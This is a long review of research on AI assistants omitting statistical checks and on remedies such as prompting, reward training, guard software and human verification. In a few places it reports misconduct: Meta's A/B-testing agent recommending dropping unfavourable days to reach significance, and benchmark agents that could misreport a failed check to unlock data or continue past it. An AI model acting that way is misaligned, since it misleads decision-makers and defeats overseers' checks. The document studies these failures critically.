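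One of the analyses compared two models for predicting sales, and the preferred model had a mean squared error of about 134 million. The square root, about 11,600, is roughly how far a typical prediction missed, in whatever unit the sales were recorded. A manager would need to compare that with a normal week's sales to know whether the model was useful, but the explanation didn't include this comparison. A marketing associate who reviewed it wrote that there didn't "seem to be any obvious deficiencies". The analysis did include validation, but only on a fifth of the data, or five or six weeks' worth.

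The way the analysis was presented affected how many people noticed its simplest flaw. The AI was asked to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the analysis was in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine did when it was in separate steps. Only four of nine did when each step also listed two alternative methods. These groups are very small, and the model, Llama 3.1, is old. Virk and Liu also did not ask anyone to review analyses written by people, so the study can't show whether an AI's text is harder to criticise than a colleague's.

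In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 analyses without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Three people read each analysis, and for 31 of the 40, two of the three found no major error. This is good evidence that agents can do work that experts accept. But for each question, the accepted analyses included some that supported each side, so someone who read only one report would not learn that an equally acceptable analysis had reached the opposite conclusion.

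A report can also look complete and rest on a mistake that no standard diagnostic covers. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) gives the example of an AI analysis that finds a jump in children's reading scores in 2023. The report includes the usual diagnostics and properly corrected standard errors, but the test had changed its scale and pass mark that year. The calculation is correct, and a school board could not tell this report from a valid one. The example is an argument, not an experiment, but it resembles the false shipping trend in the KDnuggets report. In both cases, the missing knowledge was about how the data were produced.

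### Experience with data

Analysts at the software company who were used to drawing conclusions from data were better prepared to catch such mistakes. They tended to start with a plan that included what the result should look like and what might go wrong. Knowing Python mattered less, and several analysts who had never used it translated the assistant's steps into a database language they knew and compared them with what they would have done themselves.

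Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 graduate students who used Google's Gemini in a data science course. In a timed exercise without AI, technically experienced students did significantly better than novices (p = 0.027). With AI, the difference was no longer significant. They conclude that AI may offset the advantage of experience under time pressure. But with only 36 students, the difference could have stopped being significant without shrinking much.

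Students' technical experience still predicted their homework grades when they had plenty of time and could all use AI. Each extra point of experience went with a grade about six points higher, although the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 12. Familiarity with language models did not predict grades. According to the activity logs, students often missed chances to ask Gemini to explain its code or evaluate a result. A language model labelled those logs, and its labels for how students used AI were correct in only 71% of the cases that a researcher checked.

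Expert reviewers may gain less from an assistant than novices do. *Comparing human-only, AI-assisted, and AI-led teams on assessing research reproducibility* had teams of researchers reproduce published social science results and look for errors. Teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT did worst. They were 25 percentage points less likely than the others to propose thorough robustness checks, and 33 points less likely to carry them out. Teams that used ChatGPT as a helper also found about 0.7 fewer major errors per team than teams without it. Both groups knew how to check an analysis, so using ChatGPT may have distracted the assisted teams from checking.

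Experts can prevent many failures when they have fixed points at which to intervene. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out whole research projects. On its own, it produced a critical failure in 72 of 100 runs. In another 100 runs, a person had to approve the research question, the method and the publication, and fixed code replaced the model's own code for preparing data and estimating effects. The failure rate fell to 16%. A smaller follow-up suggests that the human approvals and the fixed code each contributed.

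The 16% figure probably makes the assistants look more reliable than they are. In the same 100 runs, reviewers judged that 35% had no credible way of separating cause from effect. The researchers may not have counted a flawed project as a failure if the person in charge had refused to approve it. Refusing also takes expertise, and a shop owner asked to approve a regression that hadn't been validated would see little reason to object.

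### Use at work and documented harm

Little is known about how often people in the owner's position ask assistants to analyse data. In Virk and Liu's surveys, 18 of 26 marketing and sales professionals used tools such as ChatGPT for this daily or weekly. With so few people, the true share could be from about half to 86%. The respondents were also recruited online, and all of them already used marketing data at least monthly. Surveys of scientists find that most use language models in their work, but these surveys usually group data analysis with writing and programming.

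*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta, gives a more detailed record. It describes an agent that helps the company's staff with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. The most common requests were for results (45%), while 20% concerned diagnostics and the health of an experiment and 5% were conceptual questions. The system's instructions required a data-integrity check with every set of results, so staff did not have to remember to ask for one.

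That check could not stop users from searching for the answer they wanted. Some asked whether the new version was significantly better in any seven-day period. One asked for a valid reason to remove a date so that the result would become significant. In several sessions, the agent itself recommended such techniques, including dropping days with unfavourable readings.

Suppose a four-week experiment compares two versions that perform equally well. If the analyst tests each week separately, the chance that at least one week shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Searching every possible seven-day period raises that chance further. Such a search once took an analyst hours, but the agent returns each result in seconds. Daley and colleagues now audit completed sessions for requests for such searches. They don't report how common the requests were or whether any results led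 Meta to launch a product.

This is about as close as these studies come to documenting harm. None of them follows an unchecked AI analysis into a published paper or a business decision and measures the damage. The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that harm is rare, because people don't investigate errors they haven't noticed. If the shop owner doubles the advertising budget and sales stay flat, he or she may blame the weather. A company that does trace a bad decision to an assistant's analysis has little reason to publicize it.

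### Compared with no help

Many users of AI assistants have no statistician to ask, though critics usually compare the assistant with a competent one. Enríquez and colleagues mention a nurse who could study patient outcomes without waiting for an analyst, and a teacher who could find out whether a lesson plan worked. Without an assistant, these people might do no analysis, or average a column in a spreadsheet without looking for faulty entries. If one person in a group of 100 has a recorded age of 700 instead of 40, the average age rises by 6.6 years. An assistant that catches this error but doesn't check the residuals has still improved the analysis. Trained researchers also skip or fail to report most checks, so it is unrealistic to expect flawless work from a free assistant.

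The best evidence for this view comes from an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in spring 2024. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, randomly assigned 986 consultants to use either ChatGPT (GPT-4) or web searches and programming sites. Both groups had a short training session. Each consultant then attempted two of three data science tasks, and 487 finished both. The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. The table shows how far each group scored below 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI.

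| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and combining data in Python | 63 points below | 14 points below |
| Checking and interpreting statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below |
| Predicting football results | 43 points below | 26 points below |

The statistics task is the most relevant to omitted checks. Consultants had to correct a faulty analysis plan of the kind ChatGPT might produce, and interpret residual plots. Using ChatGPT closed more than half of the gap between the consultants and the data scientists. Consultants who already knew how to code did even better with ChatGPT, finishing 5 points below the data scientists, compared with 21 points below without it. But everyone was told to look for problems, so the task shows that an assistant can help people evaluate a plan when they know it needs evaluating, which the shop owner does not know.

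The prediction task was closer to the owner's question because consultants also had to judge how far to trust their own model. On this task, even experienced coders using ChatGPT scored 20 points below the data scientists. According to BCG's summary, consultants with ChatGPT were more likely than the others to be misled by the AI, but they still scored higher on average.

The benefit lasted only as long as the consultants had ChatGPT. When they later answered five technical questions without it, they did no better than the control group. They had also become too optimistic about what it could do, which gave them less reason to check its answers. For each of four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did.

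Some features of the experiment probably favoured ChatGPT. The participants were highly educated consultants, and the research team included employees of BCG and OpenAI. But GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the same consultants would probably score higher today. Still, a randomised comparison is much better evidence than users' own impressions. *Vibe Econometrics* cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI help and believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

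The assistant's advice is not always better than no help, though. An unaided shop owner would probably order stock based on last year's sales or an average month's. In the earlier calculation with ten useless predictors, the plain average forecast new months better than the regression did. In that case, an owner who followed the assistant's reply would be worse off than one who had never asked, and probably more confident. With good predictors, the regression would forecast better than the average, but the assistant left out the validation that would show the owner whether it does.

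## Experiments on why checks are skipped and what helps

Models that know the textbooks may skip checks because the user did not ask for them, because the instructions favoured finishing the job, because training did not reward valid inference, or because no software stops an analysis when a check is missing or has failed. Ignorance is not the main cause in these models. Each of the four explanations suggests a remedy, and researchers have tried most of these. A remedy can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, since detailed instructions, for example, might help a model whatever made it skip the check.

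### The user did not ask

Vilakati (2025), in *Prompt engineering for accurate statistical reasoning with large language models*, compared four ways of requesting the same analysis. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each analysed two invented data sets: the blood pressure of 40 patients, half of them on a new drug, and the body mass index (BMI) of 30 schoolchildren, half of them on a plant-based diet. The table summarises the prompts for the blood pressure data.

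| Style | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot (a bare request) | Perform a t-test |
| Explicit instruction | In five steps, test for normality, test for equal variances, choose the right t-test, report it, and interpret it in plain language |
| Chain of thought | Think step by step about whether the data are normal, whether the variances are equal, which test to use and what the results mean |
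| Hybrid | Test both assumptions, choose between two named t-tests, put the results in a table and interpret them |

Microsoft's Copilot graded each reply from 0 to 1 on assumption checking, choice of test, completeness and interpretation. The next table gives the totals out of 4.

| Style | Blood pressure, GPT-4.1 | Blood pressure, Claude | BMI, GPT-4.1 | BMI, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
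| Explicit instruction | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Chain of thought | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hybrid | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

After the bare requests, the models scored zero for assumption checking in three of the four cases. The exception was Claude, which did everything right on the BMI data. The BMI prompt was only to analyse the data, while the blood pressure prompt named a t-test, which may have suggested that the user had already chosen the method. In the abstract, Vilakati recommends hybrid prompts as the most accurate, but explicit instructions scored at least as well in every column.

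The grading is weak evidence. Copilot was built on OpenAI's models, so it may have missed the same errors as GPT-4.1. Vilakati was the only human reviewer and agreed with all of Copilot's marks after reading them, which is less convincing than agreement between people who grade separately. The result was also close to guaranteed, because three of the prompts told the models to check normality and variances, and one of the four marks was for those checks.

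Vilakati printed the data, so readers can work out how skipping the checks affected the results. For blood pressure, it made no difference. The two groups are the same size, so the ordinary and Welch t statistics are identical, and both p-values are below 0.0001. For BMI, the ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.044, Welch's test gives one just above 0.05, and the rank-based test that Vilakati considers correct gives 0.016.

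Most of that disagreement comes from one child with a BMI of 52.3; the next highest is 33.8. Without that child, Welch's test and the rank test both give p-values of about 0.03. Before choosing a test in a real study, an analyst would want to know whether somebody had mistyped that BMI. None of the prompts asked about implausible values, and replies could earn full marks by following the test-then-choose procedure that Rochon and colleagues found unnecessary.

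The more serious problem is that only users who already know which checks to run can write the detailed prompt. Vilakati concedes that explicit instructions require a solid understanding of the statistical process. The chain-of-thought prompt sounds less demanding, but it also named both assumptions. The shop owner would need to have heard of autocorrelation to ask for a test of it.

Brown and Spillias recommend that the owner also attach the data, describe how they were collected, and include worked examples that pair a question with the right method. Since a novice may not have accurate examples, they suggest attaching a tutorial or a software package's guide instead. They advise settling the method before an agent carries it out, so that nobody makes statistical decisions in passing while writing the code.

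Of these, describing the setting is the best-supported option for someone without training, because it brought the newer models Zhang and Coston tested to near-perfect scores. The owner could explain that December is always busy, that advertising peaks before Christmas, and that they will use the forecast to decide how much stock to buy.

Asking an open-ended question may also help. For simple summaries, Vilakati preferred a prompt that asked which measures to report, given the distribution, without naming any. Several models answered it well for ten skewed numbers with a mean of 123 and a median of 110. The owner could similarly ask which checks a forecast needs and have the assistant run them. Vilakati did not try such a question on the two harder data sets, so its effect there is unknown.

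### Pressure to finish

The original instructions in DMAIC-Bench, the benchmark of industrial projects, did not mention that an agent could finish by stopping early. Peng and colleagues tested whether this omission explained why agents tended to continue after a failed check. They added a paragraph stating that a project which stops at a failed precondition is complete and correct. In it, they told agents to report which precondition failed, the value that failed it, and what the plant must do before work resumes. They also stated that continuing would earn no reward and that a short report would lose no marks. The paragraph named no particular check, threshold or method.

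All 13 models then repeated the 97 tasks. The table shows the share of correct decisions for six of them.

| Model | Stop or divert, original | Stop or divert, with permission | Continue, original | Continue, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21% | 42% | 79% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% | 38% | 81% | 77% |
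| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 25% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |

GPT-6 Astra improved far more than any other model. The other 12 all stayed below 50%, and their average rose only from about 18% to 29%. Pressure to finish therefore seems to explain much of GPT-6 Astra's failure to stop and a small part of most other models' failure.

GPT-6 Astra improved on decisions to stop or divert, getting 41 of 52 right instead of 12, but got worse on decisions to continue, getting about 166 of 248 right instead of 203. Its total number of correct decisions therefore fell slightly. The total may exaggerate the harm, because an agent that stops too soon never reaches the later decisions in that project, so one mistake can count several times. Stopping early is also often less harmful than acting on invalid results. A factory that wrongly halts an analysis loses some time, while one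 that trusts bad inspection data may ship faulty boards. The trade-off is avoidable, since Claude Fable 5.1 gained 27 percentage points on one kind of decision and lost nothing on the other.

The agents probably did not ignore failed checks to save effort. Peng and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same project, and runs with forbidden analyses took about 12% longer than runs in which the agent made every decision correctly. The comparison covers only five projects, and the runs used different versions of the data.

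The added paragraph combined permission to stop with advice on what to do and information about scoring, so the first experiment could not show which of these mattered. Peng and colleagues ran a second experiment with GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had changed the most and the least in the first. Each model attempted 32 tasks three times under each of five sets of instructions, for 960 runs in all. The agents received the original instructions, the permission, a reworded permission, a plain statement of the rules about which checks must pass, or warnings from the software while they worked.

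The main measure was how many of 16 matched decisions a model got right both when the check passed and when it failed. Permission raised GPT-6 Astra's average from 2.3 to 10.0, and the reworded version had nearly the same effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged under two with the permission and under five with the rewording.

Stating the rules had the opposite pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on decisions to stop or divert rose by 25 points to 44% (95% interval for the gain, 11 to 42 points), and its accuracy on decisions to continue barely fell. The software's warnings added another five points to its accuracy on decisions to stop or divert, which could easily be chance. With the rules, GPT-6 Astra gained 12 points on decisions to stop or divert, which could also be chance, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell by 42 points (95% interval, 14 to 65 points).

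One model evidently needed the rule, and the other needed to be told that it could act on a failed check. These were only two models, chosen because they were extreme, so the results don't show which case is more common. Adding "stop if any check fails" to a prompt may therefore produce a better analysis or an agent that stops too easily. To find out which, a user would have to try the instruction both on data that should pass the checks and on data that should fail them.

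### Training that rewards the right p-value

Developers can easily train models on mathematics and programming because software can check the answers. This is harder for statistics because real data rarely come with a known correct analysis, and code that uses the wrong test can still run without errors. *Fisher-R1* avoids this problem by simulating the data. A language model wrote a program for each of 27 statistical methods, and the researchers corrected the programs. Each program generates data suited to its method, runs the method and stores the p-value as the correct answer. The researchers varied the subject, sample size and strength of the effect to produce 8,642 tasks, some with missing values or outliers.

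In one task, a company sends 200 web requests to two groups of servers and wants to know whether response times differ. The times are heavily skewed. The stored answer uses the Mann–Whitney test, which gives a p-value of 0.018. Welch's t-test gives 0.071, which reverses the decision at the 5% level.

The researchers trained two small open models from Alibaba's Qwen family in two stages. In the first stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the teacher and worked through 4,611 of the tasks, following the same order of steps each time. It looked at the columns, examined distributions and missing values, checked the assumptions of the method it was considering, chose and ran a method, and drew a conclusion. The researchers discarded attempts with the wrong result or an unusable format and trained the small models to imitate the remaining 3,851.

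In the second stage, the model attempted each task eight times, and training made it more likely to repeat whatever it had done in the attempts that scored above the group's average. The score for an attempt was

0.9 × exp(−|z(p) − z(p*)|) + 0.1 × d

where p is the reported p-value, p* is the stored one, and d is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if not. The function z is the one P-Bench uses, here capped at 5. In the server task, the Mann–Whitney test earns the full score of 1. Welch's test is 0.55 standard errors away from the stored answer and leads to the wrong decision, so it earns about 0.52. An attempt without code or a readable answer earns nothing.

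The table shows how the smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, performed on P-Bench after each kind of training. "Close p-value" is the benchmark's strict score.

| Training | Easier tasks, correct decision | Easier tasks, close p-value | Hard tasks, correct decision | Hard tasks, close p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Imitation only | 51.6% | 30.2% | 33.5% | 14.3% |
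| Reward only | 81.6% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 25.2% |
| Imitation, then reward | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |

Imitating a teacher that checked its assumptions made the reward more effective afterwards, but did not by itself make the model more accurate on a single attempt. The larger, 14-billion-parameter model reached 64.2% and 33.0% on the strict score, about the same as GPT-5.4.

Much of this gain came from finishing more tasks. The researchers examined one attempt by the 7-billion-parameter model at each of the 425 tasks, before and after training. Attempts that broke down for operational reasons fell from 185 to 36, and strict successes rose from 124 to 212. Among attempts that did not break down, the success rate hardly changed, from 52% to 54%. That comparison somewhat understates the improvement, because the trained model probably completed harder tasks on which the original had broken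 down.

The choice of method gives better evidence that judgement improved. Among attempts that did not break down, wrong choices fell from 21% to about 7%. On tasks that called for Spearman's rank correlation, successes rose from 7 to 42 out of 55. Of the 213 remaining failures, 78 involved a wrongly specified model or method, and 65 involved outliers, missing values or other problems with the data. On tasks where the researchers had planted such data problems, the trained model's strict score was only 23.1%.

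Like P-Bench's scoring, the reward gives no credit for running a diagnostic, so training encourages checks only insofar as they improve the p-values. The stored answers follow convention. A company that cares about average response time may have good reason to compare means, as Welch's test does, but the training penalises that choice. Each task involves only one hypothesis test at the 5% level, so Fisher-R1's training would not teach an agent to correct for testing the shop's ten predictors.

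### Explanations from training that remain conjecture

*Fisher-R1* shows that rewarding valid inference can improve a small model, but not why commercial assistants omit checks. One common explanation is that companies also train assistants on human preferences. People compare two replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers trusted answers more when the explanation was longer and less when the answer expressed doubt. If the people who rate replies react the same way, training on their ratings would favour answers that sound confident and complete. Most raters would not notice a missing normality check, so the omission would not lower their ratings.

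An experiment measured the readers' reactions, but the link from those reactions to omitted checks is conjecture. Brown and Spillias cite research showing that models are overconfident in their own statistical recommendations, and that larger models are more so. This fits the explanation, but it is a weak test because larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on ratings from ordinary users and the other on ratings from statisticians, and count how often each recommended checks without being asked.

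The text that models learn from may matter as much as the ratings. Shatz notes that published studies often report no checks of assumptions, so a model trained to write what usually comes next would tend to go straight from the method to the result. Zhang and Coston's results give some indirect support for this. Without guidance, the newer models did best on the employment data, which their training text had probably discussed. But that comparison involves only three data sets, which also differ in other ways.

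### Software that refuses to continue

Developers can surround a model with software that checks its work instead of changing how the model tends to behave. In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of data-analysis agents, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that even an agent with perfect tools and reasoning could go wrong without any visible sign if it had no disciplined workflow. They recommend checking key steps along the way.

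*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) introduces RADAR, which does this for data handling. RADAR sits between the agent and the files. It starts by cataloguing them, recording which parts it has inspected and which it has not. The agent then requests each operation, such as loading a table or running a query, in a structured form and states which tables it will use. Before running a query, RADAR compares it with what it has recorded about those tables. If the two conflict, RADAR rejects the query with an explanation, and the agent has to revise it.

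Suppose an agent queries total sales for "United States", but the country column contains only "USA" and "Canada". An ordinary program would return an empty result or a total of zero. RADAR rejects the query and lists the values that do exist. It rejects the query only if it has a complete list of the column's values, because a value missing from a preview may appear further down the column.

In another example, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying how to match the rows, so every entry in one ranking was paired with every entry in the other. This produced a neat table of 25 rows, most of them meaningless. When RADAR blocked the same operation and required a matching rule, the agent paired the entries by rank.

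Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly reviews its own plans, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Both used the same language model. Silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR, and tasks with no answer fell from 84 to 24. The researchers looked for silent errors only in runs that scored zero, so they did not count hidden mistakes in partly correct answers.

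The two systems differ in many ways, so the drop of 116 overstates what the checks achieved. A fairer comparison is with RADAR when its checks, feedback and automatic repairs are switched off, which produced 377 silent errors. By that measure, these features prevented 88 errors, or about 23%. Even with them on, RADAR was faster and cheaper than DS-STAR on the 104 tasks of one benchmark. It averaged 89 seconds per task and cost $1.16 in total, compared with 307 seconds and $3.47 for DS-STAR.

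Silent errors still occurred in 27% of tasks. RADAR reduced faulty table operations the most, from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%. Errors in choosing which data to analyse fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can detect that a join has multiplied the rows, but it has no record of which customers or dates the user meant.

RADAR's published rules cover file contents, column names, joins and the form of the answer, but not statistical assumptions. A developer could add a rule that withholds a prediction interval until the agent has tested the residuals for autocorrelation. Such a rule could fail if the software relied on the agent's report of the test. In some DMAIC-Bench tasks, Peng and colleagues kept the next batch of data locked until the agent declared that a check had passed. The software did not verify the declaration, so an agent could unlock the data by misreporting its result.

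A lock also works only when the next analysis needs data that the check does not. Testing the shop's residuals requires the sales figures, so software cannot withhold them until the test has passed. Validation is easier to enforce, because the owner or a program could keep the last six months of sales out of the file until the assistant had committed to a model.

A fixed rule can also be wrong. Software with a 5% threshold would have stopped Hyndman and Athanasopoulos from using their model of US consumption, whose autocorrelation was too weak to matter. A developer could instead require the agent to explain why it was continuing, but then someone would have to judge the explanation.

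### Generate but verify

Andrew Gelman's blog post *Generate but verify* proposes leaving that judgement to people. It begins with a dilemma from Gary Smith, the economist who tested assistants on questions from his teaching. Smith argues that someone who knows the answer does not need a language model, and someone who does not know it cannot trust one.

Bob Carpenter objects that verifying an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Carpenter can never remember the commands for drawing a chart, yet he can tell whether the code a chatbot writes is correct. Gelman concludes that chatbots are good at generating answers and bad at verifying them, and that much of the trouble comes from people who use chatbots to generate answers and then skip the verification.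 He sees the same division within statistics, where fitting a model and checking it are separate jobs.

How much this helps depends on what the user has to verify. A forecast is fairly easy to check. Once the assistant has forecast the six months that the shop owner kept back, the owner only has to compare the forecast with the till records.

The advertising coefficient is much harder to verify, because no record shows what sales would have been with a smaller budget. The owner could vary the budget at random for several months and compare the results, but that would take time and might lose sales. The owner also can't tell whether a standard error is right by looking at it. Carpenter's argument applies better to charts and code, whose faults often show when someone runs them, than to conclusions with hidden faults.

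The simplest option is to ask an assistant to do the checking, but in the KDnuggets test a review session approved a false trend in shipping times. A commenter on Gelman's post tests the reviewer by planting inconsistencies in documents before asking a model to compare them. The model typically finds all of them, along with a few real ones that several rounds of human review had missed. The shop owner could run a similar test by adding a column of random numbers to the sales file under a plausible name. If the assistant lists that column among the drivers of sales, it has probably not checked significance properly, although a sound test would also give a false positive about one time in twenty.

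Other readers disagree about how much work verification takes. One needs half an hour to write a complicated database query, while Claude writes one almost instantly. Claude's query is usually wrong, but it is written so clearly that the mistakes are quick to find. Another reader finds that checking plausible text is more work than writing it, and that finding a subtle bug is harder than writing the code. A third had a model write plots and consistency tests, which exposed bugs in code that the reader had written and used for months.

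None of them reports timing the work, and all of them know enough to recognise a mistake. An owner who cannot read a residual plot has to learn how or pay someone who can. For people without a statistician, that is likely to be the largest burden of using the assistant's advice safely.
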